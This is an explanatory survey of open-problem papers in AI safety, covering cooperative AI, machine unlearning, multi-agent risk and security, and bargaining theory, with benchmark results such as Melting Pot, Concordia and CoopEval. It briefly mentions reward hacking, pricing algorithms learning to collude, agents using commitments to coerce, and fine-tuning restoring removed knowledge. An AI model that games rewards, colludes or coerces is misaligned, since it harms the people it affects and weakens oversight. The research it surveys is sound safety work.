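# Open-problem papers on machine unlearning, multi-agent risk and cooperative AI

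## What open-problem papers are and which ones are compared

An open-problem paper is a research paper that mainly presents unsolved questions and reasons for working on them. Researchers in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, have written many such papers since 2016. Some cover the whole field, while others, mostly from 2020 or later, cover one part of it, either cooperation between AI agents, the removal of dangerous knowledge from a trained model, or how groups of agents can fail or be attacked.

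*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) became the model for open-problem papers. It covers accidents, meaning harm that the designer did not intend, and presents five problems as ready for immediate experiments. It groups them by where a design goes wrong. The designer may give the system the wrong objective, which leads to harmful side effects or to "reward hacking", where the system scores well without doing what the designer intended. The objective may be right but impractical to check often. Learning may also go wrong despite a correct objective, because the system explores dangerously or meets conditions unlike those in its training.

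Amodei and colleagues' treatment of side effects shows how an entry in such a paper, unlike a bare list of worries, explains why the obvious remedies fail. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for moving a box across a room, and a vase stands in the way. The robot will probably knock the vase over, since the reward doesn't account for it. Adding a penalty for breaking the vase does little good, because the room may hold any number of other breakable things. So Amodei and colleagues consider penalizing change in general, measured as some distance d(s, s₀) between the room's present state, s, and its initial state, s₀. But this gives the robot a reason to resist every change, including those made by other people. It is better to compare the present state with the one the room would have reached had the robot stood still, though standing still is not neutral if the robot is halfway through carrying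 a heavy box. Researchers can then work on finding a comparison and a distance measure that penalize damage like the broken vase but not harmless changes.

### How the genre differs from its neighbours

A literature review reports what researchers have already found. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write that existing surveys of machine unlearning give broad overviews of the techniques, whereas their paper, *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, examines the constraints that limit what those techniques can do for safety. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer holds or shows chosen knowledge or behaviour, while its other abilities stay intact. The paper still devotes a section to current methods, and most open-problem papers contain some reviewing. *Concrete Problems* also mixes the two, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) describes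 it as a taxonomy drawn from a survey of 170 papers. Amodei and colleagues reviewed earlier work at length where there was much of it and concentrated on defining the problem where there was little. A fair test is whether a paper would still serve its purpose without its open questions, as a review would.

A single organisation's research agenda also consists of questions, but they are chosen to serve that organisation's purposes. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, lists promising ways to avoid conflict between transformative AI systems, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The Effective Altruism Foundation presented the text as its own agenda. The Center on Long-Term Risk now hosts it. The Center says it is concerned with the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale, and it ranks conflict among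 the most important sources of that risk. The online version of the agenda begins by referring readers elsewhere for the organisation's current priorities. An agenda can lapse when an organisation's priorities change, though its questions may be as open as before. The comparison includes Clifton's agenda because most of its questions are of interest to people who do not share the Center's priorities.

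In practice people use the labels loosely. The Center on Long-Term Risk has called *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) a research agenda, despite its title. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) also call their proposal in *Foundations of Cooperative AI* a research agenda, though it is a call by two academics to anyone willing to take it up and isn't part of an organisation's programme.

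Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* as a risk taxonomy, which sorts possible harms into classes. It covers three ways in which groups of agents fail and seven conditions that make failure more likely. It counts as an open-problem paper here because it also gives research directions for every class. They concede that the seven conditions may overlap and may leave something out, which is a real weakness in a taxonomy but matters little in a list of problems to work on.

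In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025) start from a threat model, a description of who might attack a system and how. They distinguish this approach from Hammond and colleagues' catalogue because they want to anticipate attacks that have rarely been seen in practice so far. After the threat model, they give a directory of open research problems.

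### The six subfield papers

The table lists these six papers by date. Lengths are approximate and include references. The length and number of authors given for the multi-agent security paper are from its April 2026 revision.

| Paper | Date | Authors | Length (characters) | Sponsor or home institution | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clifton | January 2020 | 1 | 131,000 | Effective Altruism Foundation; Center on Long-Term Risk | Find technical and governance measures against conflict between transformative AI systems |
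| Dafoe and colleagues | December 2020 | 8 | 238,000 | University of Oxford, DeepMind, University of Waterloo | Make cooperation an explicit subject of AI research |
| Conitzer and Oesterheld | February 2023 | 2 | 51,000 | Carnegie Mellon University; support from the Cooperative AI Foundation and Polaris Ventures | Develop a game theory of highly advanced AI agents, with a view to cooperation |
| Barez and colleagues | January 2025 | 19 | 98,000 | University of Oxford and others | Identify the limits that keep unlearning from being a complete answer for AI safety |
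| Hammond and colleagues | February 2025 | 44 | 407,000 | Cooperative AI Foundation | Classify the risks that appear or worsen when advanced agents interact, and suggest remedies |
| Schroeder de Witt and colleagues | May 2025, revised April 2026 | 24 | 311,000 | University of Oxford and others | Establish a field for securing networks of interacting agents |

Five of the six deal with interaction between agents, and their authors overlap heavily. The 2025 risk report lists 44 authors, including Clifton, Conitzer and Oesterheld; Hughes, Leibo and Larson, three of the eight people who wrote the 2020 paper *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*; and Schroeder de Witt and three of his later co-authors. Some of the papers are also linked by funding. According to the Centre for the Governance of AI's web page on the 2020 paper, that paper led to the creation of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which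 then supported Conitzer and Oesterheld and published the 2025 report. Agreement among these papers that a problem matters is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among five independent groups.

The 2025 report lists 44 authors, but Hammond and colleagues state that authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, so a given claim may not have the support of all 44. They order the names by size of contribution, from the lead author to the advisers.

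### The field-wide surveys

*Concrete Problems* counts as a field-wide survey because of its ambition, although it covers only accidents and leaves privacy, fairness and military use to others. Five years later, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) covered more ground. Two of its four authors, Schulman and Steinhardt, had also worked on the 2016 paper. It sets out four areas for work on machine learning (ML): withstanding attacks and rare events, detecting hazards, giving systems the right aims, and protecting the surroundings in which people use them, for example against cyberattack. For each area, it gives a motivation and directions for the next few years. Hendrycks and colleagues complained that researchers accept that safety matters but don't know which problems to put first.

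*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024) covers only large language models but lists more problems. It describes eighteen challenges and draws more than two hundred research questions from them. The challenges fall under scientific understanding of the models, methods of development and deployment, and the models' effects on society.

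The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2025) came out of an international meeting of researchers in Singapore. It groups technical work into assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. It is of interest mainly because a broad group accepted these priorities.

The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gathers the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings and how people might manage them. It is written mainly for policymakers. By the test above, it is closer to a literature review than to an open-problem paper, but it identifies gaps in the evidence, which readers can compare with the problems that the specialists chose.

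Hammond and colleagues group the 2016, 2021 and 2024 papers as mainly concerned with the safety of a single system. This is broadly right, although Amodei and colleagues briefly discussed other agents as one way of thinking about side effects. Even if the surveys left a gap, the narrower papers may not fill it.

### What to ask of each paper

The six papers have different aims, so it would be unfair to judge them all by one standard. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* proposes a field, and succeeds if researchers take up its questions and make progress on them. Barez and colleagues criticise a method, so their paper should be judged by whether later experiments confirm the limits they describe. A taxonomy of risks should cover the failures that later occur, and a threat model should describe attacks before they happen.

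Even so, some questions apply to every paper. What does it claim, and does the claim rest on a proof, an experiment, a past event or an analogy? Has anyone since solved its problems or shown that they were badly posed? What did the authors gain by keeping to a narrow subject, given that a dangerous system may fail in several ways at once?

### Fine-tuning, agents and payoff tables

The papers assume some vocabulary that newcomers will lack. A language model is a neural network that continues text. Its behaviour depends on a huge collection of numbers called weights. To train it, developers show it text, measure how badly it predicts what comes next, and shift every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. Fine-tuning continues this process after the main training, usually on a much smaller set of chosen examples. Each step replaces the weights w with w − η∇L(w), where L is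 the error on the examples, ∇L(w) is the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step.

A company might fine-tune a model to draft contracts or to refuse requests for help with weapons. To do this, it needs either the model's weights, which some developers publish, or a service through which the developer runs the extra training for customers. A small set of examples can change the model's behaviour a good deal because the model builds on what it has already learned. This is a problem for unlearning. Barez and colleagues cite several studies in which a little fine-tuning restored knowledge that had supposedly been removed.

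An AI agent is a system that pursues a task by choosing and carrying out actions, without a person deciding each step. Many current agents consist of a language model in a loop. The model proposes an action, such as a web search or a payment, ordinary software executes it, and the model receives the result and chooses again. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues give booking travel, managing calendars and negotiating purchases as examples. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, though Schroeder de Witt and colleagues also use the word for an AI system that delegates a task to another. Two or more agents that make their own decisions and affect one another form a multi-agent system. Under the definition that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use, agents can affect one another by changing a shared environment, without exchanging messages, so two pricing programs that only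 monitor each other's prices would qualify.

Several of the papers analyse such systems with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its basic tool is the payoff table. In the table below, agent A picks a row and agent B picks a column, neither knowing the other's choice. Each cell shows what A receives, then what B receives, and higher numbers are better.

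| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore gets more by defecting whatever B does, and since the table is symmetric, the same is true for B. Both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating. Neither can do better by switching alone, so mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium, and it is the only one in this game. Clifton's example is an arms race in which both states would be better off disarmed, but neither wants to disarm while the other builds.

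Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation is a Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from 3, 3 to 5, 0 is not, because it leaves B worse off. The table also describes a mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' interests partly agree and partly conflict. A and B both prefer 3, 3 to 1, 1, but A's preferred outcome of 5, 0 is the worst one for B.

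The order of the payoffs matters more than their exact values. Clifton takes from Macy and Flache a general test for a social dilemma, a game in which everyone gains if all cooperate but individual reasoning may still lead to defection. Let R be the payoff when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating against a defector. The test requires R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, along with at least one of T − R > 0, which Clifton calls greed, and P − S > 0, which he calls fear. The table above meets the first three conditions with 3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 5, and it has both greed (2) and fear (1). The third condition means that steady cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other, which would give each agent an average of only 2.5 here. Conitzer and Oesterheld set the payoff for exploiting a cooperator at 4 instead of 5, and Clifton uses zero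 and negative numbers throughout, but the argument is the same.

The table does not show whether the agents will meet again, whether they can talk beforehand, or whether either can make a binding promise that the other believes. Any of these conditions can make cooperation sensible for a self-interested agent.

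## Open Problems in Cooperative AI (2020)

The people who design AI agents partly determine whether those agents meet again, talk beforehand or make promises that hold. Dafoe and colleagues wrote *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* to persuade AI researchers to treat cooperation between agents as a subject of its own. They had a first draft in August 2019 and finished the paper for a 2020 workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Seven of the eight authors worked at DeepMind. The authors admit that they are especially impressed by deep learning and by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. They therefore wanted tasks in which cooperation is crucial to success and can be measured.

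Dafoe and colleagues define cooperative AI as AI research that helps individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. Researchers in multi-agent systems, game theory, human-machine interaction and social platform design already worked on this. Dafoe and colleagues write that the new field is "not the union of these existing areas" but a bet that certain conversations between them would be productive. The field takes the agents' preferences as given. Alignment is the task of making a machine's preferences match its user's intentions, which they call a vertical problem because the user has priority over the machine. Cooperative AI deals with horizontal problems, between two or more principals whose preferences all count.

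"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" also warns that without a technically precise scope, the term "cooperative AI" could acquire an "amorphous cloud of meaning" and come to include aligned, trustworthy and beneficial AI. The paper's definition only partly prevents this. One can check whether an arrangement in a given situation is a Pareto improvement for the agents involved, although choosing among several such improvements is a matter for bargaining theory. But the definition excludes little research. Machine translation, voting systems and privacy-preserving data analysis, all of which the paper discusses, can help people improve their joint welfare.

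Dafoe and colleagues argue for a new field partly on the grounds that machine learning had concentrated on the wrong games. They sorted papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", which they concede are a rough proxy, and then counted citations. In machine-learning and reinforcement-learning papers, around 10–15% of multi-agent citations went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. They also cite a classification of 144 distinct games with two players and two options each, the vast majority of which leave some room for cooperation. However, the classification doesn't measure how often each game occurs in practice. Dafoe and colleagues believe that pure conflict is rare in the real world, but they don't demonstrate it.

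Four of them, joined by Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, made the argument to a wider scientific readership in *Cooperative AI*, a 2021 comment in *Nature*. They wrote that self-driving vehicles were mastering the natural world but were still novices at coordinating with other cars and pedestrians. They attributed this to "methodological individualism" in AI research, roughly the habit of studying one intelligent system at a time. The University of Waterloo reported that they called for more research on cooperative games and norms, and for collaboration with fields such as psychology, law and history.

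### How the paper sorts cooperation problems

The most important dimension is how far the agents' interests agree. Two agents only have to coordinate if whatever benefits one also benefits the other, and they cannot cooperate at all if one's gain is always the other's loss. Most situations fall in between and are called mixed-motive. In these, agents may have reasons to lie or break promises. Even in a fierce rivalry, adding a third player usually gives two of the players an opportunity to cooperate, if only against the third.

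Problems also differ by who is cooperating. Machines can exchange information faster than people, but a machine that works well with other machines may fail with humans. Dafoe and colleagues cite self-driving cars that did well among autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers who inch forward at intersections. Problems differ, too, by whose welfare the researcher has in mind. A researcher who takes an individual's perspective might build a better driver, while one who takes a social planner's perspective might look for the congestion charge that leaves all drivers best off.

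The abstract also lists strategic context, meaning the kind of game the agents face. The paper doesn't discuss it separately, but it introduces the four capabilities through small games that present different obstacles.

### Understanding and communication

Understanding means properly accounting for the consequences of one's actions and for how others will behave. In one of the paper's games, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose problem C or D. Column prefers C whatever Row does. Row mainly wants to collaborate, and gets 1 if they choose the same problem, 0 for choosing D alone and −0.1 for choosing C alone. If Row knows Column's preferences, both choose C and get 1. If not, Row should choose C only if the probability p that Row assigns to Column choosing C satisfies p − 0.1(1 − p) > 1 − p, which means p must be above about 52%. If p is lower, Row chooses D and works alone, because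 Column still chooses C.

The open problems include how a machine can learn preferences that people cannot fully state or have reason to misrepresent, and how it should handle beliefs about other agents' beliefs. Agents also need to find better equilibria that none of them has experienced, which takes more understanding than maintaining an existing one. But more understanding can also reduce cooperation. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, agents that reason all the way back from the end defect immediately, while agents that reason fewer steps may keep cooperating.

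Knowing the payoffs is not always enough for players to cooperate. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both hunt stag. A hunter who hunts stag alone gets −1.2, and hunting hare gives 0 whatever the other does. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. One hunter can solve the problem by announcing "stag", because if the other believes it, the announcer does best by hunting stag.

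Communication is harder when agents lack a shared vocabulary or have reason to deceive. Machines can develop their own languages in training, but these typically lack key features of human language, such as building complex meanings out of simple parts. Delay also limits what agents can do together. A message takes between 3 and 23 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a rover there has to make many decisions itself. Teaching is difficult to learn because the teacher finds out how well it did only after the student has learned. For mixed-motive settings, Dafoe and colleagues ask which norms machines should follow, such as declaring that they are machines, and how to design rules that give agents an incentive to be honest.

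### Commitment and the lane change

Agents who understand each other perfectly and can talk freely may still fail to cooperate, because neither can make a promise the other has reason to believe. Dafoe and colleagues give an example from busy traffic. Car A wants to cross several lanes, and car B will make room only if A commits to moving on rather than staying in B's lane.

| What happens | A gets | B gets | A gets if staying costs a penalty of 2 |
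|---|---|---|---|
| B makes no room | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B makes room and A moves on | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B makes room and A stays in the lane | 4 | −1 | 2 |

B decides first, so B must predict what A will do with the room. A would get 4 by staying and 3 by moving on, so A would stay and B would get −1. Refusing gives B 0, so B refuses. Both end up with 0, although A could have got 3 and B 1. More information won't help B, who has already predicted A's behaviour correctly. An ordinary promise won't help either, since A would gain by breaking it.

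With a penalty of 2, staying is worth only 4 − 2 = 2 to A, so A moves on. B can then expect 1 instead of 0, so B makes room. Nobody pays the penalty, but facing it gets A 3 instead of 0. Any penalty above 1 would work if A were certain to pay it for staying. If A expects to pay the penalty of 2 only with probability q, staying is worth 4 − 2q, and A moves on only if q is above one half. B also has to know about the penalty before deciding.

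A commitment is unilateral if one agent can make it alone, and multilateral if it requires several agents to consent. It is unconditional if it holds whatever happens, and conditional if it depends on events or other agents' actions. In the lane change, a unilateral and unconditional commitment by A not to linger is enough, because B sees it and moves first.

The Prisoner's Dilemma requires a stronger commitment, because B gains by defecting even if A is sure to cooperate. If A instead commits to cooperate if and only if B does, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, under the payoffs used earlier. One party can rarely make such a commitment alone, since it must bind itself to a pattern of behaviour, not just a single act. Program equilibrium, in which programs can read each other's code, is one theoretical way to make one. In society, most conditional commitments are probably multilateral,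 like contracts, but unilateral ones can add up to a collective commitment. Under the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, for example, US states pledge their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, on condition that enough other states do the same.

The open problems for AI researchers are to develop languages for writing commitments, algorithms that find the best commitment to make, and ways of predicting how others will respond. Dafoe and colleagues also discuss ways to make commitments credible, including reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and secure hardware. For instance, tamper-proof recordings from a car's sensors could show afterwards whether A had stayed in the lane.

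### Institutions

Imposing the penalty on A usually takes an institution. Dafoe and colleagues use the word broadly to cover conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, and norms that people enforce through informal sanctions, as well as courts and governments. A traffic authority could fine A, or a reputation system could make other drivers less willing to let A in next time. So the four capabilities overlap, but institutions, unlike the other three, are mostly features of an agent's surroundings.

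One open question is how mixed groups of humans and machines will create and enforce norms, and whether an algorithm can predict which norms will work well. Another is whether the formal requirements that theorists place on voting rules still make sense when machines take part. People could also state what they want from an institution and let an AI system design it. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the result might perform better but be harder to understand, which matters for institutions such as elections, where trust depends partly on simplicity.

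### Whether cooperative skill can be separated from coercion

When a group cooperates, outsiders may suffer. Dafoe and colleagues mention criminals who trade through hidden markets that have their own reputation systems, and pricing algorithms that might learn to collude without explicit communication. Cooperative skills are also useful for coercion, or getting something by threats or force. An agent that understands another's weaknesses can exploit them, and whatever makes a promise credible can also make a threat credible.

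"Open Problems in Cooperative AI" nevertheless hypothesises that large, widely shared gains in cooperative skill are beneficial on the whole. Its main argument is that the gains from cooperation add up, whereas gains in coercive skill largely cancel out if everyone has them, much as two chess players who both train stay about even. It also argues from history that larger cooperative structures have tended to do better than smaller, parasitic ones.

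The first argument depends entirely on the gains being widely shared, and companies may well sell the best negotiating agents to whoever pays most. The historical argument is even weaker. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that competition between groups plausibly drove the growth of these structures, so the structures' success isn't clear evidence for cooperation.

The paper's version of Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other, shows how hard the separation is. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. If neither swerves, both get 0. The ability to commit, which made the lane change work, lets one driver extort the other here. A driver who credibly commits to going straight leaves the other with no better option than to swerve. Both then do better than in a crash, but the committed driver gains 0.5 at the other's expense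 compared with both swerving. If both drivers commit, they crash.

Dafoe and colleagues suggest that multilateral commitments may favour cooperation over coercion, which seems partly right. In a game of Chicken, a driver who expects 1 from mutual swerving will not sign a contract that gives only 0.5. But if the other driver can first commit to going straight, the first driver expects 0 without the contract and will sign it. Requiring consent from the parties also does not protect outsiders, such as the customers of a price cartel whose members all agreed to it. Researchers can probably favour cooperation through the choice of mechanism, as long as nobody can make binding threats outside it. It is much harder to see how they could teach an agent to understand others only for cooperative purposes.

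### Melting Pot

Leibo and Graepel co-wrote the 2020 paper and soon helped build the kind of test they had called for in it. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presented 21 simulated worlds, called substrates, for two to sixteen players. In one of them, *Clean Up*, players earn rewards by harvesting berries. The berries stop growing if the river gets too dirty, but a player who cleans the river has less time to harvest.

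Designers can train their agents in a substrate as much as they like. In the test, the agents meet a background population of agents they have never encountered. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario, and there were initially about 85 scenarios. In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and have to cope with a few unfamiliar agents. In visitor mode, they are the minority and may have to fit in with local conventions. Another test fills every place with copies of the same agent to see what would happen if everyone behaved as it does.

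Leibo and colleagues trained agents with three learning algorithms, along with prosocial versions that shared rewards among the players. Overall the prosocial agents did worse. They had learned to cooperate with one another, and defectors could exploit them. In *Clean Up*, however, only the prosocial agents did significantly better than chance. No agent learned the cooking games, in which players prepare dishes together.

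The main score is the average reward of the tested agents and leaves out the background players. Leibo and colleagues measured the background players' rewards separately and found that these players earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents. If the aim is joint welfare, as in the 2020 paper, the prosocial agents may have done better than their ranking suggests.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) follows the same principle: agents should know the substrate but face unfamiliar social situations. A later contest used the suite, with 23 teams and 51 scenarios held back for the final test. The organisers reported that the winner used a policy hand-coded for particular substrates. *Beyond the high score* (Tešić, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) then examined whether high scores in the contest reflected cooperative ability.

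Tešić and colleagues used labels marking which skills a scenario requires, such as reciprocity or following conventions. For each entry, they estimated the probability of success θ for each skill when a scenario requires it, and a general probability ρ that applies when it doesn't. The predicted score was the product of these probabilities across seven skills. The higher-scoring entries had higher ρ, while some lower-scoring entries were better at reciprocity and following conventions. They suggest that leading teams may have gained much of their advantage where cooperation brought no benefit. The hand-coded winner is good evidence for this, but the estimates are less convincing because an entry with high scores will tend to have a high ρ in any case. If a scenario requires two of the seven skills, for example, ρ enters the product five times.

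### Concordia and tests of language-model agents

The original Melting Pot left out language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) applied its approach to agents built on language models. The paper reports on a contest at NeurIPS 2024, sponsored by the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind. In Concordia, a text-based simulation, agents describe what they are trying to do and a "game master" program determines what happens. In the contest's five settings, friends chose a pub, merchants haggled, workers decided whether to strike, villages negotiated an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

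Twenty-five teams submitted agents, all using the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams could only write the code around the model, for example to give it a memory, and did not know the final scenarios or co-players in advance. Each scenario was scored from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.426, and only five agents did significantly better than a baseline "rational" agent. Scores fell by ten to twenty percentage points when a scenario required persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

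Persuasion, which can serve manipulation as well as cooperation, was the main ability that distinguished the best agents from the baseline. Smith and colleagues caution that several participants' agents had scored much higher in development, which may mean they were overfitted to the practice scenarios. The results also come from one small model, so they are weak evidence of what the strongest models of 2026 can do.

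*M3-BENCH* (2026) covers 24 mixed-motive games and compares what agents do, think and say. The top models can achieve better outcomes than humans, but humans are substantially more consistent across the three. It is risky to rely on a partner whose statements don't match its reasoning, even if the results have been good so far.

### Testing contracts, mediators and reputation

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test commitment and institutions more directly. They put six language models through four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. In single-round games with no further rules, the newer models defected nearly every time. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most games. The researchers then added mechanisms that should make cooperation worthwhile.

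In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs make up a growing share of the population.

| Mechanism | How it works | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The models play once | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time | 0.59 | 0.99 |
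| Reputation | Players change partners and see the new partner's record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Mediation | Players can let a mediator with a published plan choose for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | Players agree on payments that depend on their actions | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, each mechanism can sustain full cooperation between self-interested players. The basic strategy is to cooperate until someone defects and to defect from then on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 2, mutual defection gives each 1, and exploiting a cooperator gives the defector 3. With an 80% chance of another round, a game lasts five rounds on average. Against a partner with this strategy, steady cooperation is therefore worth 5 × 2 = 10, while defecting from the start is worth 3 + 4 × 1 = 7. But universal defection is also an equilibrium,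 and the theory does not determine which one the players will reach.

Reputation worked much worse than the other mechanisms. Players did even worse, at 0.23, when they could also see the records of their partner's earlier partners. The models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record, so a good reputation brought little reward.

The gains were also uneven. With contracts, the version of Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 1.14, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. No outcome in these games has a higher total payoff than universal cooperation, so a model can score above 1 only at its partners' expense. The argument that coercive gains cancel out does not consider this kind of unequal skill.

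### Which capabilities researchers can now measure

Researchers can now measure parts of all four capabilities, though not equally well. They test communication most directly, through negotiation and persuasion in Concordia and by comparing what agents say with their reasoning in *M3-BENCH*. These tests do not show how well agents teach people or how they cope with delays and limited bandwidth.

Melting Pot measures understanding only through its effects. An agent may do well with unfamiliar agents because it predicts their behaviour, or because its designer found a fixed policy that happens to work. *M3-BENCH* comes somewhat closer to measuring understanding directly by examining the agents' reasoning.

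Tewolde and colleagues test whether models make good use of commitment devices that always work. The experimenters enforce every contract, and a mediator always follows its published plan. They do not test the harder problem of making a promise credible when enforcement is uncertain, as in the lane change where A may escape the penalty.

Tests of institutions are the most limited. Melting Pot and Concordia test whether agents follow conventions, and in *CoopEval* the models propose contracts and mediators and vote on them. This is a small piece of institutional design, but it involves only a few players and no humans, so a social planner could not use it to learn which rules would work for a large population of people and machines.

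Dafoe and colleagues also asked for environments that test an agent's disposition to coerce others. Melting Pot can show whether the tested agents leave others worse off, but not whether they do so through threats or ordinary competition. Concordia tests whether agents can discourage antisocial behaviour, not whether they make threats themselves.

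## Research agendas on conflict and commitment between AI agents

Dafoe and colleagues organized their 2020 paper around four capabilities that help agents cooperate. Clifton, earlier that year, and Conitzer and Oesterheld, in 2023, started instead from failures of cooperation. They asked why agents that understand their own interests would still end up in a damaging conflict, and what those agents could commit to beforehand to avoid it.

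Clifton uses "cooperation failures" to cover destructive conflict, coercion, and social dilemmas that destroy value over a long time. He thinks the losses from these failures may grow massively as the parties become more powerful. AI may change how well agents can make credible commitments, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. Clifton sorts his research questions into six groups.

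| Group | A typical question |
|---|---|
| Strategy and governance | Which distributions of power carry the least risk of catastrophic conflict? |
| Credibility | How will AI affect whether others believe an agent's promises and threats? |
| Peaceful bargaining | Which strategies avoid conflict and still appeal to rational agents? |
| Current AI methods | How does cooperation deteriorate as agents see less of each other's actions? |
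| Humans in the loop | When do people believe an AI agent's commitments? |
| Foundations of rational agency | How should an agent choose when its choice is evidence of what similar agents will do? |

Conitzer and Oesterheld keep to game theory, and they begin by answering the view that well-aligned agents would not need it. In their example, two agents each choose a quality from 0 to 7 for their half of a service, and the service is only as good as the worse half. Each agent's payoff is the quality of the service plus a bonus, which is 4 for the agent that chose the lower quality, or 2 each if they chose the same. If both choose 7, each gets 9, but an agent that drops to 6 gets 10. Undercutting the other agent by one level pays off in the same way at every level above 0, so the only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, where each gets 2. Adding more levels makes the bonus small relative to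 the scale and can bring the agents' interests as close as one likes to perfect alignment, but the only equilibrium is still 0.

They then take up six topics, ordered roughly from familiar to strange. Agents can play repeatedly, or disarm by taking turns giving up options. They can reason that a copy of themselves will choose as they do, read each other's code, or take into account that they may exist only in another agent's simulation. The sixth topic, how to choose among several equilibria, affects the other five.

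Even familiar ways of securing cooperation are fragile. Conitzer and Oesterheld cite a model of repeated play on a social network in which the players suddenly went from full cooperation to none as conditions gradually changed. Disarmament works only if neither side ever gains by stopping partway, and no quick method is known for determining whether a large game has a suitable sequence of steps.

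### Why rational parties fight

War wastes resources, so both sides would always prefer some division of the stakes to fighting. Clifton gives three explanations of why rational states fight anyway, taken from a 1995 article by the political scientist James Fearon. The sides may be unable to commit to a settlement, they may have private information they have reason to misrepresent, or they may be fighting over something that can't be divided.

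Clifton largely sets aside the last explanation, using an argument from Robert Powell. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100 to each, war would do 10 worth of damage to each, and the first has a 60% chance of winning. War is then worth 60 − 10 = 50 to the first country and 40 − 10 = 30 to the second. If they draw lots for the territory with the same odds, the lottery is worth 60 to the first and 40 to the second, because both avoid the damage. This only works if they agree on the 60% and the loser honours the result, so the other two explanations still apply.

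To see how private information causes war, suppose two countries are in a dispute over something worth 100, and war would cost each of them 10. A strong country beats a weak one 90% of the time and another strong one half the time. Each country knows only its own strength and thinks the other is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong country therefore expects to win 70% of the time, so war is worth 70 − 10 = 60 to it. Because a weak country can claim to be strong, a settlement that guarantees peace has to offer each side at least 60, but there is only 100 to divide. If war cost each side 25 instead, a strong country would accept 45, and an equal split would satisfy both sides. Clifton cites a general result of this kind by Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay, in whose model a peaceful settlement exists if and only if war is costly enough. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) make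 the stronger claim that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power.

Two countries may also fight because they cannot commit to an agreement, even if both know all the facts. A country that is growing stronger may sincerely offer generous terms today, but nothing stops it from demanding more later, so its rival may prefer to fight now. Clifton mentions an experiment in which people playing a war game fought much more often when they could not enforce agreements.

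Agents that share all their information and can sign binding contracts may still disagree about what is fair. Suppose the whole of a resource is worth 10 to agent A and 5 to agent B, smaller shares are worth proportionately less, and both get nothing without an agreement. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives each agent half of the resource, worth 5 to A and 2.5 to B. An egalitarian solution equalises the gains, which gives A one-third and B two-thirds, worth about 3.3 to each. If A commits to accepting no less than half and B to no less than two-thirds, their claims add up to seven-sixths of the resource, so both get nothing even though each followed a reasonable principle of fairness.

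### Programs that read each other's code

Software agents might overcome some of these problems by letting others see how they decide. In a program game, which Moshe Tennenholtz analysed in 2004, each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program can read the other's source code before it acts.

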